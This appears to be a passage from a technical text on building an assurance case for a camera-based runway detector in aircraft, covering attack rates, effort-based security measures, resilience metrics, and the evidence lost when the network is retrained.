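Suppose $p=0.001$ and attackers succeed half the time, so $s=0.5$. Attacks contribute as much as chance failures when $a$ is about 0.002, meaning that 0.2% of landings are attacked. At that rate, an airline with 100 landings a day would face about one attack every five days. That seems far-fetched, so an applicant might conclude that attacks hardly matter.

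That conclusion depends on chance failures being fairly common. As they become rarer, fewer attacks are enough to dominate the total. If the applicant improves the detector until $p$ is one in a million, attacks contribute as much as chance failures when they occur on one landing in 500,000, which for the same airline is one attack in about 14 years.

We cannot estimate $a$ in the same way as a breakdown rate, because that method assumes that future landings resemble past ones. Nobody attacked any of the 3,000 trial landings, so the rule of three would give $a<0.001$ with 95% confidence, and attacks would add less than 0.0005 to the failure probability. This estimate is useless because, while a worn connector fails at much the same rate regardless of current events, someone may acquire a grievance next year, or wait to attack until the airline depends on the detector.

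The two quantities also affect each other. An attacker who has found a pattern of lamps that works half the time is more likely to use it than one whose best pattern works once in a hundred attempts. If the attacker publishes the pattern, $a$ and $s$ may both rise suddenly for every aircraft with the same network. An applicant who cannot estimate what an attacker stands to gain or lose, as the patrol calculation required, should leave $a$ out and concentrate on $s$.

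### Measuring an attacker's effort

The value of $s$ depends on how hard the attacker tries. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed building this into the measure. Reliability engineers describe a system by the time until it fails. Littlewood and colleagues replace time with the effort $E$ that an attacker spends until a breach, and describe security by the probability of surviving a given effort $e$:

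$$R(e)=P(E>e)$$

An attacker's effort can include money, time, skill and experience. It also includes work that the system's owner never sees, such as weeks spent on a substitute network at home. A bribe counts too, even though the attacker pays it in an instant and it involves no period of system use.

The applicant could then claim, for example, that an outsider without access who spends up to 20 working days and £2,000 has less than a 5% chance of success. By the rule of three, 60 independent failed attempts would support this figure. Sixty attempts by one hired team are not independent, though, because the team learns from each one.

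Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and raised most of the difficulties themselves:

- Attackers probably try their best ideas first, so success becomes less likely per unit of effort as they continue. But they also learn about the system, which makes it more likely. Nobody knew which effect was stronger, or whether they cancel out.
- The simplest model treats ten attackers who spend a day each as equivalent to one who spends ten days, which is doubtful.
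- After the first breach, others may need almost no effort to repeat it, so breaches come in clusters.
- An owner who wants the probability of a breach per year also has to know how much effort people will spend in a year.

They recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because researchers could observe enough breaches there to test the idea.

Experiments followed quickly. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reported a pilot experiment, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. For *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded their activity. The researchers hypothesized that attackers go through a learning phase with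 little chance of success, then try standard attacks, and finally invent new ones. A companion paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), noted that very little work had quantified this process.

The later survey *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) covered work published between 1981 and 2008 and found it "strikingly unclear" whether most methods for quantifying security were valid. Researchers had rarely compared their methods with data, and had borrowed many assumptions from other fields. One of these is the exponential model of breaches that Jonsson criticised, which *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) still described as a frequent assumption in cybersecurity.

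An absolute effort figure for the runway detector would therefore be weak evidence. Data from students attacking a computer are also a poor guide to how much effort a man with a van would need. It is safer to compare the effort needed with and without the coordinate check. If a hired team needs 3 days to deceive the system without the check, and a similar team fails in 20 days with it, the check has probably helped, whatever the shape of $R(e)$.

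### Two bad days with the same average

Measuring resilience requires a record of performance over time. Suppose a detector normally finds the runway on 98% of approaches, until an update to the camera software changes the exposure across the fleet and the detection rate falls to 60%. After 4 hours, technicians apply a partial fix that raises the rate to 90%, and after another 20 hours they restore the old software. With the same update, a competitor's detector falls only to 85% but stays there for 24 hours.

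A common way to summarise such a curve is the area between the normal rate and the actual rate $q(t)$:

$$\int \big(0.98-q(t)\big)\,dt$$

This is $0.38\times4+0.08\times20=3.12$ for the applicant's detector and $0.13\times24=3.12$ for the rival's. If each fleet makes ten approaches an hour, each detector misses about 31 more runways than usual.

Now suppose the safety file sets a minimum detection rate of 0.80, because at lower rates pilots would have to do without the display too often. The applicant's detector is below this minimum for 4 hours, and the rival's never is. A resilience claim needs both the area, which measures the total loss of service, and the minimum, which limits how bad any single hour may be.

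*A Formal Framework for Dependability and Resilience from a Software Engineering Perspective* (Guelfi, 2011) gives a mathematical basis for distinguishing dependability from resilience. The framework compares performance with a nominal level and a lower tolerance threshold. It treats performance between the two levels as a tolerated shortfall and performance below the threshold as failure. The table applies this framework to hourly readings from the two detectors.

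| Quantity | Applicant: 0.60, then 0.90 | Rival: 0.85 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Total area lost | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Tolerated part, between 0.98 and 0.80 | 2.32 | 3.12 |
| Failed part, below 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Readings below 0.80 | 4 | 0 |

The tolerated part is smaller for the applicant's detector only because some of its shortfall was too deep to count as tolerated. Guelfi defines resilience as an improvement from one version of a system to the next, and offers a weaker form that requires only the tolerated part to fall. A supplier that replaced the rival's detector with the applicant's could claim resilience in this form, even though the number of failures had risen from zero to four. A certifier should insist on Guelfi's strict form, which requires both the tolerated part and the number of failures to fall. The claim should also specify the interval between readings, since the same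 4 hours would count as 24 failures if readings were taken every ten minutes.

People may also score the same performance differently. In one of Guelfi's examples, three people rate a software platform on two properties, and one of them cannot judge the second property. The weighted score is 0.61 with this person included and −0.06 without, so excluding them changes the platform's rating from acceptable to unacceptable. For the detector, the file should state whose record of a missed runway counts, the pilot's or the system's own.

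### One top claim and three arguments

An assurance case can combine the three kinds of claim without putting them on a common scale. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US defence department, describes a robot that passes separate security and safety reviews even though a subtly altered input could make it move dangerously. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and never try such an input, while the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable without considering what the input could do. The paper proposes a single top-level claim about the whole system, covering its intended results and its risks, supported by evidence from every team.

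For the runway detector, the top claim could be: "Within the ODD and for as long as the certificate lasts, the camera system finds the runway at the agreed rate and shows a wrong position without a warning no more often than the authority has accepted." Three separate arguments support it.

| Argument | Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | With no attack and no recent change, fewer than 1 landing in 1,000 fails | 3,000 clean landings and tests on whole image sequences |
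| Attack | An outsider with 20 days and £2,000 has less than a 5% chance of success | Trials by hired attackers and an analysis of the coordinate check |
| Change | After a change, the detection rate stays above 0.80 and is back to normal within two days | Simulated changes and service records |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step in such a case to be deductive, so that the top claim must be true if the supporting claims are. That usually requires a side condition, which needs its own evidence. Here the side condition is that chance, attack and change, as the three claims describe them, cover every way in which the top claim could be false. This does not quite hold, because none of the three arguments covers some combinations. For example, somebody might set out the lamps on the night after a repainting, when the pilots have seen warnings all day and begun to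 ignore them. This combination is a defeater, and Bloomfield and Rushby want the team to answer it, change the system or the case, or record why it accepts the doubt.

The three arguments also share assumptions:

- The parameters $\theta$ on board are the ones the engineers tested.
- The stored runway coordinates are correct.
- The pilot notices a warning and acts on it.
- The ODD describes the landings that the airline actually makes.

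The file should state each assumption once and name its owner, and every argument that relies on it should cite that entry. If the stored coordinates for one airport are wrong, the check there may reject correct positions and accept false ones, which weakens all three arguments at once. The applicant therefore cannot treat the arguments as independent and multiply the confidence in each to get an overall figure.

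A separate danger is that evidence for one argument gets used for another. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true ($\ell_1$) and how likely if it were false ($\ell_0$). One measure they discuss divides the difference between the two by their sum:

$$\frac{\ell_1-\ell_0}{\ell_1+\ell_0}$$

Suppose the engineers want to know whether the detector's chance of failure per landing is 0.0002 or 0.002. A clean record over 3,000 landings has a probability of about 0.55 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second, so the measure is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. Now suppose the claim is that the detector resists deceptive lamps. Nobody set out any lamps during the trial, so the record was equally likely whether or not the claim was true, and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such figures in practice,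 but asking the question informally would expose the same mistake.

### What retraining undoes

When a supplier retrains the network after an airport repaints its runway, the aircraft gets a new $\theta$, but most of the evidence is about the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a closely parallel case, in which a team has checked its method of judging test results against the previous version of a system and the requirements have since changed slightly. The old check is no evidence about the changed requirements, and it has zero weight unless the team knows more about how the method works.

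Retraining affects each of the three arguments:

| Argument | What retraining puts in doubt | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The new network has made no landings and may have lost old skills | Replaying recorded landings, plus new images of the changed runway |
| Attack | The hired attackers worked against the old network, and somebody may have tampered with the new training images | A new trial with the same budget, and checks on the new images |
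| Change | The new network may react differently to the next change | Repeating the simulated changes |

Replaying recorded landings is much cheaper than flying new ones. If the airline saved the images from its 3,000 landings, the supplier can run them through the new network on the ground. This works because the pilot wasn't using the detector to fly, so the aircraft would have followed the same path with either network. If the detector had been steering, different outputs would have changed the path and therefore the images. The supplier must also keep the recorded images out of the retraining, or the test will measure how well the network memorized them.

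The recordings can reveal lost skills, but they contain no landings on the repainted runway. Suppose the airline then makes 50 landings there without a failure. That shows only that the failure probability at that airport is below about 0.06, so the original claim of 0.001 does not yet apply there.

Repeated retraining can also make a passed test weaker evidence. A network with a true failure probability of 0.001 has a 5% chance of completing the 3,000-landing test without a failure. If the supplier trains and tests ten such versions, and their failures are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. The applicant should therefore record every version it tested, including those it discarded.

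A new network can look more resilient than the original because its normal detection rate is lower. If an update lowers the detection rate to 0.85 for 24 hours, the area lost is 2.4 for a network whose normal rate is 0.95 and 3.12 for one whose normal rate is 0.98. The claim should therefore keep the original 0.98 as its reference unless the authority agrees to change it.

Some evidence remains valid after retraining, because retraining does not alter the camera, the position program, the stored coordinates or the pilots' procedures. If the coordinate check catches nearly every wrong position whatever the network returns, much of the attack argument can also be kept. This is a good reason to base as much of the case as possible on parts that retraining does not change, although the engineers still have to confirm that the new network and the check work together.

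Kapusta and colleagues make a declaration of assurance depend on continuing work to maintain it, which must follow a plan and include fresh validation at intervals or after particular events. For the detector, the applicant and the authority could agree on these events before certification: a new $\theta$, a new camera, a change to the ODD, or a published attack on a similar network. For each event, they would specify which evidence lapses, who has to replace it, and whether pilots may use the detector in the meantime.
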